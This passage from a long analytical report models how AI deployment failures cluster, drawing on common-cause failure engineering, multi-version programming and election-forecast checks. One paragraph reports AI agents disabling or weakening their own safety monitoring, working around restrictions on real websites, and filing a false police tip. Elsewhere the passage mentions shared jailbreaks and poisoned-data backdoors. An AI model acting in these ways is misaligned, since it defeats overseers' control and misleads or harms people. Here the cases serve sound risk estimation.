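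Building the test's question set requires the probabilities that the original model gives to each option, which outsiders can't get for many commercial models. Zhang and colleagues also did not evaluate the test against providers who deliberately disguise a model's origin. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead checks whether a suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order of the original's training examples, but usually only the developer has that order.

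Models can behave similarly without sharing an ancestor. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) built family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models by comparing how they continued short passages of text. The method reconstructed the known relationships among five models descended from Mistral 7B. But it placed the OPT and Pythia families close to a Falcon model, probably because their developers trained them all on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. In the failure equation, such a link belongs in the data effect D, not the base-model effect B. The distinction matters because a faulty update to one of these models would not reach the others.

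When the evidence doesn't divide models into clear groups, an analyst can let the correlation between two base models' effects depend on how similar the models are, as forecasters do for states. Tieman and Markou provide one possible measure. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

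If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance between them is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. Shared patterns make the joined text compress further, which reduces the distance. The raw distance was misleading because models further apart had slightly more correlated errors. This relationship reversed only after the researchers removed the part of the distance that came from how often each model used particular characters.

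The adjusted distance had an average rank correlation of −0.22 with shared errors after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. The relationship was negative on all ten benchmarks, but it is too weak to determine a correlation between two models by itself. The distance is better used to set a prior that other evidence can change.

Jo and colleagues found that errors seemed uncorrelated among OpenAI's models, and among 40 income-predicting models of a single type, until the analysis included other kinds of model. An analyst looking for hidden lineages should therefore include models that are very unlikely to be related. On the more varied HuggingFace leaderboard, the researchers found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their skill in particular subjects.

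### Averaging over possible groupings

Tests of lineage leave some uncertainty, and the forecast should include it. Suppose the base models with 40 and 30 users may have a common ancestor, so that one shock would hit all 70 users. Before testing, the analyst gives this a 30% chance. If a test has the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, Bayes' rule turns a positive result into a probability of

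(0.3 × 0.878) / (0.3 × 0.878 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 97%.

A negative result would lower the chance of a real link to 5%. The prior matters a great deal. If only one pair in a hundred were related, a positive result would raise that chance to only 47%.

The analyst then draws a grouping in every simulation run, according to its probability:

| Chance of a common ancestor | 10 or more fail | 70 or more fail |
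|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34% | 0.020% |
| 5%, after a negative test | 0.34% | 0.024% |
| 30%, before testing | 0.32% | 0.044% |
| 97%, after a positive test | 0.26% | 0.098% |

Before the test, separate lineages are the most likely grouping. Using only that grouping would put the chance of 70 or more failures at 0.020%, less than half the averaged figure. Slightly raising the correlation between every pair of deployments across the two models would not solve the problem, because the danger is that one event hits all 70. In a simulation of several years, each run should keep the same grouping throughout, since a model's ancestry doesn't change.

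With more than a few models, there are too many possible groupings to list by hand. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) shorten the list in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*. They repeatedly test whether any candidate is unusually similar to the target, set aside the closest one, and stop when no remaining candidate stands out. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the resulting set included both ancestors 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. The trials used small open models whose ancestry was documented. The method doesn't give a probability for each grouping, so the analyst still needs a prior to weight them.

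Credit analysts have a similar problem with loans that don't fit one category. In *Bayesian Clustering for Portfolio Credit Risk*, Frei lets each loan belong partly to several groups and estimates the membership weights together with the correlations and default probabilities. Partial membership suits a deployment that uses two base models, but it is less suitable when a deployment uses only one and the analyst doesn't know which, because the whole deployment then fails or survives with that model.

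All this evidence about lineage comes from ordinary answers, which are plentiful, so an analyst can infer the groups without waiting for severe failures. Using the groups to forecast severe failures also assumes that models inherit dangerous flaws in the same way as ordinary mistakes. The groups could overstate how widely a flaw is shared, because fine-tuning may remove it from one branch of a family, or understate it, because a poisoned data source may put the same backdoor into models that otherwise have little in common.

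### Where the comparison with elections fails

Every state reports a result in every presidential election, even if its winner was never in doubt. Forecasters can therefore measure about 50 polling errors at once and see how much of the error was shared. No such regular check exists for severe AI failures. In the example with four base models, a shock to at least one of them would occur about once in 300 years if the probabilities stayed constant. This lack of results affects the estimates of the shock probabilities, the baseline for severe failures and the shared evaluation error c more than it affects the estimated groups, which can come from benchmark answers.

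A deployment that doesn't fail gives little indication of how close it came to failing, whereas a poll that misses by six points is informative even if it picked the right winner. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) makes a similar point about insurance. When a base model starts to behave badly, it affects all its users without any outside trigger like a storm, and the event's severity has no obvious scale. This weakens the case for any particular heavy-tailed distribution, because there are no measured severities to compare with it.

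States also change slowly, whereas a developer may replace a base model within months. This makes the base-model effects harder to estimate, because much of the record concerns models that are no longer in use. An analyst can start from the previous version's estimate and widen the uncertainty, but a change in training methods could make the old record irrelevant.

The groups also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that retiring a widely used model can alter many businesses' risks at once. If the developer of the least-used model in the example withdrew it and its ten users moved to the most-used one, the most-used model would have 50 users. The chance of 50 or more failures would rise from 0.02% to 0.10%, with no change in the safety of any model. The simulation therefore needs an up-to-date list of which model each user relies on, and for longer forecasts it should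 allow users to switch models.

Attackers are the most serious difference, because they look for weaknesses that many targets share. Polling errors have no counterpart, since nobody chooses the state where the polls will fail. The model treats the probability of a shock as unrelated to a base model's number of users, but a popular model is a more valuable target. Suppose attackers cause base-model shocks with a total probability of 0.32% a year, divided among the models in proportion to their users:

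| In one year | One base model | Split 40, 30, 20, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more fail | 0.34% | 0.34% |
| 40 or more fail | 0.34% | 0.15% |
| 90 or more fail | 0.34% | 0.02% |

Using more base models makes medium-sized events more likely if the shocks are accidents, because each additional model adds more of them. This may not hold for attacks, because attacks that would all target a single model may instead be spread across several.

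Attackers can also undermine the assumption that shocks to different base models are independent. Under that assumption, two or more of the four models in the original example would have separate shocks in the same year only about once in 260,000 years. But an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works on one model will probably try it on the others the same day. The hierarchical model accounts for this only through the global shock, so the global shock's 0.02% probability has to include every attack that works on models from different developers.

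## Estimating rare shared failures from few events

The example with four base models put the probability of a global shock at 0.02% a year, which no record of AI failures can confirm. Engineers who assess nuclear plants, aircraft and power networks face the same difficulty, because they often see one component fail but may wait decades to see a component and all its backups fail together. Their methods combine the few joint failures on record with judgement, and the better methods show how much of the estimate comes from each.

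### Two models for three redundant units

Suppose three identical pumps each fail at a rate of 1% a year, and engineers have records of 100 failure events at similar plants. Only one pump failed in 95 of the events, two failed together in four, and all three failed in one. That makes 106 pump failures, 11 of them in shared events.

The beta-factor model splits each pump's failure rate p into a private part and a common part that disables the whole group. If f is the common-cause fraction, then

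rate at which a given pump fails alone = (1 − f)p

rate at which all three fail together = fp.

The estimate of f from the records is 11/106, or 10.4%, so all three pumps fail together at an estimated rate of 0.104% a year. If the pumps failed independently, the chance of all three failing in the same year would be one in a million, about a thousand times lower.

This model has no place for an event that disables two pumps and spares the third. The alpha-factor model does. Its parameters α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the shares of failure events that involve exactly one, two and three units, here 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, give a formula that turns these shares into rates. For three units,

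rate at which a given pair fails and the third survives = α₂p / m

rate at which all three fail together = 3α₃p / m,

where m = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ is the average number of units that fail in an event, here 1.06.

| Rate per year, from the same 100 events | Beta-factor model | Alpha-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| A given pump fails alone | 0.896% | 0.896% |
| A given pair fails, third survives | 0 | 0.038% |
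| All three fail together | 0.104% | 0.028% |
| At least two fail together | 0.104% | 0.142% |

The beta-factor model treats every double failure as a triple failure. It overstates the risk almost fourfold if the plant needs only one working pump, but understates the risk if the plant needs two, as a majority vote needs two correct voters.

The alpha-factor model seems to be the better fit for AI deployments, but it needs more data. It fits better because shared causes often affect only some deployments. For example, copies of one model cheated in 58% of cases after seeing a teammate cheat. It needs more data because a group of 100 deployments has 99 free shares to estimate, and for severe failures nearly all of them would have to be estimated without any observed events.

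### Combining plentiful and scarce data

The alpha-factor model separates p, which engineers know well, from the α values, which they hardly know. They can estimate p from every unit's record, even if nobody noted what the other units were doing. Only the α values require records of joint failures, which are much scarcer.

Troffaes and colleagues illustrate this with two power lines that supply the same customers, using fictional numbers typical of north-east England. Over 12 years, the lines had 11 failure events, three of which cut both lines. Counting each double event as two line failures, that makes 14 failures in 24 line-years. National statistics suggest that such a line fails 0.175 to 0.525 times a year, and that 10–20% of events cut both lines. Combining the local and national figures gives an estimate of 0.19 to 0.24 double failures a year, slightly below the 0.25 from the local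 record alone. The range is narrow because the local record includes three double failures.

It becomes much harder when the joint failure has never happened. In another example, four units have had 36 failure events: 35 single failures, one double failure, and no event that disabled three or all four. The estimated share of events that involve exactly j units is

(nⱼ + s·tⱼ) / (N + s).

Here, nⱼ is the number of such events on record, N is the total number of events, and tⱼ is the share the analyst expected beforehand. The parameter s is the weight of that expectation, measured in events, so with s = 10 it counts as much as ten observed events. The table gives the results for the failure of all four units, for which nⱼ is zero.

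| Expected share before the data | Weight (s) | Estimated share after 36 events |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (every outcome equally likely) | 4 | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 0.11% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 0.026% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.014% |

The highest estimate is about 185 times the lowest, although all four estimates use the same data. More quiet years would not make the estimates agree. If two analysts use the same weight but start with expectations that differ by a factor of 50, their estimates will still differ by a factor of 50 after any number of events, as long as none of those events disables all four units.

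Troffaes and colleagues therefore replace the single prior with a set of priors and report the lowest and highest results. They choose the range for s by asking how quickly an analyst would change their mind. The upper limit is 10 if the analyst would need ten single failures in a row to halve their highest estimate for multiple failures. The lower limit is 1 if one multiple failure would be enough to halve their lowest estimate for single failures. If the prior expected share for all four units can be anything from 0 to 0.5%, the resulting estimate ranges from 0 to 0.11%. The estimated share of single failures varies only from 96.7% to 97.8%, because with 35 events the choice of prior has little effect.

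The interval accurately reflects the data, but it also depends on the limits the analyst sets on the priors. It excludes the 2.5% in the table because that figure starts from an expectation of 25%, far above the 0.5% the analyst considers the highest reasonable one. We have no body of experience with severe AI failures comparable to the national statistics on power lines, so the set of priors would have to be much wider.

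### Scoring what the units share

Nuclear engineers sometimes have to set the common-cause fraction for new control software that has no recorded failures. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do this with a scoring table in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*. For eight identical processors in a reactor shutdown system, they grade eight defences against shared failure from A (weak) to E (strong). Each grade is worth a number of points, and the common-cause fraction is the total divided by 100,000.

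| Defence | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | A | 23,976 |
| Separation | A+ | 10,112 |
| Understanding | A | 7,992 |
| Five others, including testing and safety culture | C to E | 838 |
| Total | | 42,918 |

The result is 0.429, so about 43% of a processor's software failure probability comes from causes that would disable all eight. Another 57% comes from causes shared by the two processors in each of the system's four divisions, and only 0.3% comes from faults confined to one processor. The corresponding figure for a hardware failure of all eight is 0.045. The software figure is much higher mainly because every processor runs the same program.

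The fraction of 0.429 is less precise than it looks. Reliability engineers originally chose the weights by judgement, for hardware. Bao and colleagues then changed them to emphasise software, and widened the scale so that the fraction could range from 0.1% to 99.9%. No record of software failures supports the result. If the assessors had given diversity a C instead of an A, the fraction would have been 0.197.

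Still, a scoring table has an advantage over a guess, because two assessors who disagree can trace their disagreement to a specific grade. A similar table for AI deployments could grade shared base models, training data, evaluations and cloud services. Nobody has calibrated one, and an assessor could not grade a dependence that the supplier keeps secret.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

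Experiments can yield data on joint failures much faster than operating records do. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a method that some engineers were already using in aircraft and railway signals. Several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs corrects any one team's mistakes. The usual reliability calculations assumed that the programs would fail independently.

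Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

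Of the 18,962 program failures, about a fifth occurred on tests that at least one other program also failed. This share varied widely between programs. One program failed 323 times, and each time a program from the other university also failed the same test. Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. More than one student, for example, checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

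The programs were short, and the failures were wrong outputs on deliberately unusual inputs, not accidents. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting could still help, but less than it would if the programs failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million further tests, while about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes different. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies'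 models.

Ron and colleagues then tried a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. Those averages overstate how well voting protected against shared mistakes. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 tests, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that two of the three programs make.

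### Three language models and a voter

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) applies the beta-factor model to language models. The study tested a system that reads a chemical's page on a European Union website and lists the chemical's official hazard codes. Three models read the same page, and the system kept each code that a majority reported. The test covered nine substances, with ten runs per model on each. No model failed on the two substances that have only one code each, so the table gives the failures on the other seven.

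| | Failed runs | Estimated chance of failure per request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The ranges come from a set of priors, as in the work of Troffaes and colleagues, and do not account for sampling variation. The estimates assume that 80% of requests concern substances with several codes. Voting clearly beat the two weaker models, but it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone.

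The calculation also allows the voting program itself to fail:

chance of system failure = v + (1 − v) × chance that at least two models fail

Here, v is the voter's failure probability, and adding more models cannot bring the system's failure rate below it. The table uses v = 0.1%. If v were 5%, the system would fail on 8.3–10.8% of requests, which would remove most of its advantage over Gemini.

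Tunctürk and colleagues assume that a fraction of the failure probability of GPT-5-mini, the best model, comes from causes that disable all three models at once. They treat the remaining failures as independent. Raising the fraction from 0 to 100% moves the upper estimate only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because GPT-5-mini rarely fails and their calculation has no term for a cause that affects only the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen. The small change therefore doesn't show that common causes hardly matter. On substances with several codes, Gemini and Qwen would both fail on about 4% of runs if their failures were independent. If every Gemini failure coincided with a Qwen failure, both would fail on 10% of runs, and they could outvote GPT-5-mini each time.

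The experiment can't show how much the models' failures overlap. The two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, never failed on the same run, whereas about three shared failures would be expected if they failed independently. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. With only seven substances, that separation would happen by chance more than half the time. The study therefore assumes its common-cause fraction rather than measuring it. The failures are also misread documents in a test.

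The vote's only failure had a different cause. A brief server error removed Gemini's answer, and the system then required the two remaining models to agree. This left no redundancy, so the system lost a code when Qwen left it out.

### One fraction, very different disasters

Lagos and Ávila put typical beta factors, the fraction of failures that are common-cause, at roughly 1–10% for well-designed redundant equipment. Even an accurate estimate of this fraction would not determine the size of the largest events.

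Take 30 units that each fail at a rate of 1% a year, where 5% of each unit's failure rate comes from events that also disable a given other unit. Two of the models that Lagos and Ávila compare then give these rates:

| Rate per year | Rare shocks that disable every unit | Frequent shocks that disable each unit with a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A given pair fails together | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Five or more fail together | 0.05% | 0.31% |
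| All 30 fail together | 0.05% | practically zero |

Records of how many units each event disabled could help an engineer choose between the columns, but the rare shocks would occur on average once every 2,000 years.

### What a clean record shows

The simplest record is one with no shared failures at all. If a shared failure has probability π in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance of none in n periods is (1 − π)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, use the same formula for software that runs n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of π at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

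(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For small n, the approximation is too high and the exact formula is better.

| Clean years | 3/n | Exact upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Four clean years would therefore be compatible with a shared failure every other year. To show that the probability is below 0.1% a year, the value in the earlier example with 100 deployments, an analyst would need about 3,000 clean years. Counting in months lowers the bound for each month but leaves the bound for the year the same. Adding deployments does not help either if they would all fail together.

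Several base models can provide more trials. If four unrelated models run for four years, and the analyst assumes they all have the same chance of a model-wide failure, the record covers 16 model-years and the bound falls to 17%. This applies only to shocks that strike one model at a time, because n is still four for a global shock.

The bound also assumes that π stays constant, which is doubtful when developers replace their models so often.

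Testing can increase n much faster than waiting for years to pass, but not fast enough for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli consider aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years on average to produce the first failure.

Engineers hoped to avoid such tests by voting among three programs, each of which they could show to be moderately reliable. Suppose each program runs once a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run. If the programs fail independently, the chance that two fail together in an hour is about 1 in 90 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 200.

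Testing cannot justify the assumption that the programs fail independently, either. The system can meet a one-in-a-billion target only if each pair of programs fails together less often than that, and showing this takes as much testing as showing that the system meets the target. The same argument applies when an organisation relies on several AI safeguards and multiplies their failure rates.

### Records that could supply events

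Near misses are the most promising source of data because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a staged update makes the first 5 of 100 deployments fail, and the provider withdraws it before it reaches the rest. The provider knows the base model, the cause and the number of deployments exposed. An analyst could count the event as a fraction of a total failure, based on the chance that all 100 deployments would have failed if the update had continued.

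That fraction can dominate the estimate. In the example with four units and 36 events, suppose one more event disabled a single unit but had, in the analyst's judgement, a 30% chance of disabling all four. With s = 10 and an expected share of 0.5%, this near miss raises the estimated share of total failures almost sevenfold, from 0.11% to 0.74%. Organisations would therefore need to record near misses consistently, including those that look harmless afterwards.

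Cloud outages are easier to count. In their reports, providers normally name the service that failed and often the cause, so outages are useful for estimating the probability of a service-wide shock. The reports may not include which base models ran on the service or how many deployments stopped.

The developers' own disclosures concern more serious behaviour. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI could not satisfactorily explain why. In the same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions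 on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The model's identity is public in at least one case. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

To classify each event, an analyst needs to know the AI model's version and the underlying cause, as well as what the agent did. Without this information, they could count 19 cases in the alpha-factor model as 19 single failures or as one flaw that appeared 19 times, and the two counts lead to opposite conclusions about shared risk.

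New laws will add records, but mostly of extreme events. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and that New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Reports under it must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. They need not separately list the base model, the cause or the number of affected deployments, though the description may mention them. California will publish only anonymised summaries, which may not let outsiders link two incidents to one model. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has produced no records yet.

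Both laws place the reporting duty on developers, not on the organisations that use their models. If a flaw made a hundred companies' chatbots give the same wrong advice, neither law would require the companies to report it, and the developer might never learn how many were affected.

Pan and colleagues recommend registries that publish the number of deployed systems and their usage, in task-hours or tool calls, and incident reports that include those figures. To help estimate joint failures, a registry would also need to record the base model and version behind each deployment. It would have to cover periods without incidents as well as the incidents themselves, because even the 3/n bound can't be calculated without n.

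## Testing a joint model with conditional questions

Severe AI failures are too rare for an analyst to test a joint model against real outcomes. But the analyst can calculate what the model implies about one deployment if another has failed, and judge whether the answer makes sense. In October 2020, election forecasters used conditional questions like this to find faults in two prominent models before election day.

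### Why accurate single forecasts are not enough

*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates the problem with two forecasters who predict tosses of the same coin. One thinks each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of heads. The other thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that this is heads. Both give any single toss a 1/3 chance of tails. But the first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a chance of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it a chance of 1 in 3.

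*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that forecasts can be as accurate as possible about each outcome separately and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

FiveThirtyEight's 2020 election forecast did well on single states, but its joint predictions looked much less sensible. *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) tested the forecast with a method that allows for correlated results. It concluded that the site and the pollsters had done an excellent job of predicting each state's winner, though they somewhat understated Donald Trump's vote shares.

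### FiveThirtyEight's 40,000 simulated elections

FiveThirtyEight had published a file of 40,000 simulated elections, with the result in every state. Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who had helped build *The Economist*'s forecast, analysed the file in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*. He selected the simulations in which Trump won one state and counted how often Trump also won another.

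| First state | Second state | Trump's chance in the second if he loses the first | If he wins the first | Correlation of his vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | 6% | 61% | 0.81 |
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 13% | 39% | 0.43 |
| New Jersey | Alaska | 80% | 58% | 0.03 |
| Washington | Mississippi | 90% | 31% | −0.42 |

Only the first row looked right to Gelman. New Jersey is strongly Democratic, so a Trump win there would most likely mean that the polls were badly wrong or that opinion had swung across the whole country. Either should have made him more likely to win Alaska, not less. Trump won New Jersey in only about 1% of the runs, but that is roughly 400 runs, which gives the 58% a standard error of about 2.5 points. That is small enough to rule out a fluke of the simulation.

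A correlation matrix doesn't reveal this kind of fault. The correlation between New Jersey and Alaska is calculated over all 40,000 runs, and Trump loses New Jersey as expected in about 99% of them. The result, 0.03, makes the two states look unrelated and doesn't show what happens in the few runs where he wins New Jersey.

Pennsylvania shows the same problem. With a correlation of 0.43, a ten-point gain for Trump in New Jersey, from 40% to 50%, should mean a gain of about 4.3 points in Pennsylvania. The forecast had him at 47% there, so he would reach about 51% and be the favourite. But in the simulations where he won New Jersey, he won Pennsylvania only 39% of the time, because the two states moved together in ordinary runs but much less in extreme ones.

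Gelman had first suspected that FiveThirtyEight added a separate wide-tailed error to each state. A Trump win in New Jersey would then usually result from that state's own error and have little bearing on other states. That could explain the Pennsylvania result, but not a correlation of −0.42. He concluded that many of the correlations between states were also too low, which would help to explain why the forecast gave too high a probability to long shots such as a Biden win in Alabama.

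To see the connection, suppose there are 50 equally large states. The error in each has a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of k. Then

variance of the national error = σ² × (k + (1 − k)/50).

To get a national error of three points, the forecasters need a σ of 3.3 points when k is 0.8, but 5.4 points when k is 0.3, because weakly correlated errors mostly cancel out. For a candidate who trails by ten points in one state, the larger σ raises the chance of winning it from about 0.14% to about 3%.

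Nate Silver, who ran FiveThirtyEight, replied that the correlations were based on microdata (detailed records, usually of individuals). He called the issues Gelman raised "more debatable than wrong" and thought the approach was directionally right. One of Gelman's readers made a better case for the forecast, arguing that an upset too large for any plausible national swing to explain probably has a local cause. But a local cause would leave Trump's chance in Alaska unchanged, and the forecast lowered it by 22 points. The use of microdata doesn't settle the question either, because a large national polling error would probably move the results in Washington and Mississippi the same way, even though their voters are very different.

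The election couldn't settle the dispute, because Trump lost both New Jersey and Washington. In *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024), Gelman called the faults minor, since they were in the tails and did not directly affect the headline chances of winning. Such faults matter more when estimating the risk that most AI deployments fail together, because that risk is in the tail.

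### Faults in *The Economist*'s model

A reader put a similar question to Gelman's own team. Joe Biden won Ohio in 13,789 of *The Economist*'s simulations and won the presidency in all of those. In *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman thought the general pattern made sense, since a Democrat who carried Ohio would be doing very well nationally, but they doubted that the chance of an exception could be so close to zero. Their model had high correlations and thin tails, the opposite of FiveThirtyEight's.

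They then fitted the model to the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. Nearly 10% of the 150 state results fell outside the 95% intervals, and three were so low that each should occur only about once in 6,000 predictions. The misses went in both directions, so a single national error could not explain them. *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* explains that the team had not noticed earlier because they had been checking the national result and the swing states, not places like Hawaii and Wyoming. Switching to a heavier-tailed distribution helped only a little.

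The team also tested the model by changing its data. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, Gelman says they moved every Pennsylvania poll four points towards Biden and refitted the model. Its estimate for the state moved by about three points. That was reassuring, because if a model uses the state's polls and allows for their shared error, its estimate should move by more than zero but less than the full four points.

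Morris and colleagues recommended that anyone who wanted heavier tails put them in the national error rather than in separate state errors. The same advice applies to the hierarchical model of AI failures. A heavy tail on the base-model effect lets many deployments fail together, whereas one on each deployment's private effect makes isolated failures more likely.

*Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) gives two reasons to check whether a model's results look reasonable: a forecast of 50 correlated results is hard to construct without mistakes, and a forecast that updates itself must also react sensibly to polls that nobody has taken yet. The check may seem circular, since a forecaster who knew what to expect would not need a model. This becomes a real problem if forecasters keep adjusting the model until every answer looks right, because they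 have then built their expectations into it and passing the check is no longer evidence for the model.

### Conditional questions about AI deployments

An analyst can avoid some of that circularity by writing down a plausible range for each answer before calculating it. For two deployments with the same failure probability,

P(second fails | first fails) = P(both fail) / p = p + r(1 − p).

With a simulated model, the analyst keeps the runs in which the first deployment fails and counts how often the second fails too.

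In the example of 100 deployments that share a base model and a common shock, seeing one fail raises the estimated failure probability of any other from 1% to about 11%. This implies that roughly one failure in ten comes from a cause that affects every user of the model. Engineers who have traced past failures to their causes can judge whether that share seems too high or too low, even if they have no opinion about r.

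In the example with four base models, the estimate for a deployment on another provider's model rises to only 3%, entirely because of the global shock. No rise would mean that nothing can affect two providers at once, which is hard to believe when their models share so many benchmark errors. A rise to 11% would mean that changing providers gives no protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that vendors' names are weak evidence of independence, so the analyst should also check that the models are separate.

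When several deployments were approved by the same evaluation, one failure is evidence about the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test has a serious blind spot. Approved deployments fail 4.6% of the time if it does and 0.6% of the time if it doesn't, so the average failure rate is 1%. If failures are otherwise independent, one failure raises the chance of a blind spot to 46% and the estimate for another approved deployment to 2.4%. A second failure raises the estimate for a third deployment to 4.1%. If the model's estimate stays at 1% no matter how many approved deployments fail, the model omits the shared test.

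These questions about pairs can't detect every fault, so the analyst should also ask what happens after many failures. The common-shock model and the Gaussian model matched to it both give an 11% chance that one deployment has failed given that another has. But if at least ten of the 100 deployments have failed, the common-shock model makes it practically certain that all 100 have, while the Gaussian model gives only about a 1.4% chance that even 50 have. The analyst might reject the common-shock answer if they know that the provider releases updates in stages, or the Gaussian answer if they know that every customer gets updates at the same moment.

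A failure in one deployment can also lower the estimated risk for others, for instance if it leads the provider to repair the flaw. The analyst should then include the repair in the model explicitly. In FiveThirtyEight's forecast, by contrast, nobody identified a mechanism by which a Trump win in New Jersey would lower his chances in Alaska.

### Testing predictions of benchmark errors

For benchmark errors, an analyst can compare the joint model's answers to conditional questions with real counts. If the joint model predicts that a second AI system will miss 40% of the benchmark questions that the first one misses, testing the second system on a few hundred questions that the first one missed will show whether that is roughly right.

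The test should use questions that were not used to fit the model, and groups larger than those used for fitting, since a copula fitted to pairs, like Chen's, always matches the pairs. The analyst should also leave whole lineages out of the fitting data and predict how often their members fail together with the remaining models. Otherwise, close relatives will appear in both the fitting data and the test, and the predictions will look better than they would for an unfamiliar model.

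Tieman and Markou did part of this when they used the similarity of models' ordinary writing to predict shared errors on separate benchmarks. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in 37 of them. The researchers therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs, and found that the relationship was clearly distinguishable from zero on only four of the ten benchmarks. The writing and the errors came from the same 38 models, so the study tested the prediction on new tasks but not on new lineages.

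Analysts can also compare joint models with a single score. The joint log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the entire pattern of results, so lower is better. Suppose the coin from the earlier example lands tails three times in a row. The forecaster who expected independent tosses gave this a chance of 1/27 and scores 3.3. The one who expected identical tosses gave it a chance of 1/3 and scores 1.1. If an analyst scored each toss separately and added the scores, both forecasters would get 3.3.

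*The Neural Testbed* (2021) found clear differences between machine-learning systems when it scored their predictions ten at a time. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) extended the method to more complex data by scoring joint predictions at random pairs of inputs. After tuning, the systems it tested were about equally good at single predictions but differed significantly at joint predictions. Both papers score predictions of ordinary labels, but an analyst could use the same score to evaluate predictions of which AI models will miss a question.

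### Checking a model of severe failures

Held-out tests and joint scores are not yet possible for severe failures, because there are almost no joint failures to predict. A year without any failures is weak evidence for either model, since in the 100-deployment example it is nearly as likely under independence as under the common-shock model.

Adding more deployments does not solve the problem. *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* (2020) notes that 50 highly correlated state results can't measure a forecast's accuracy as well as 50 independent ones could. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for this. If a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, and the correctness of any two predictions in the same election has a correlation of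 k, then

variance of measured accuracy = σ²(1 − k)/(NT) + σ²k/T,

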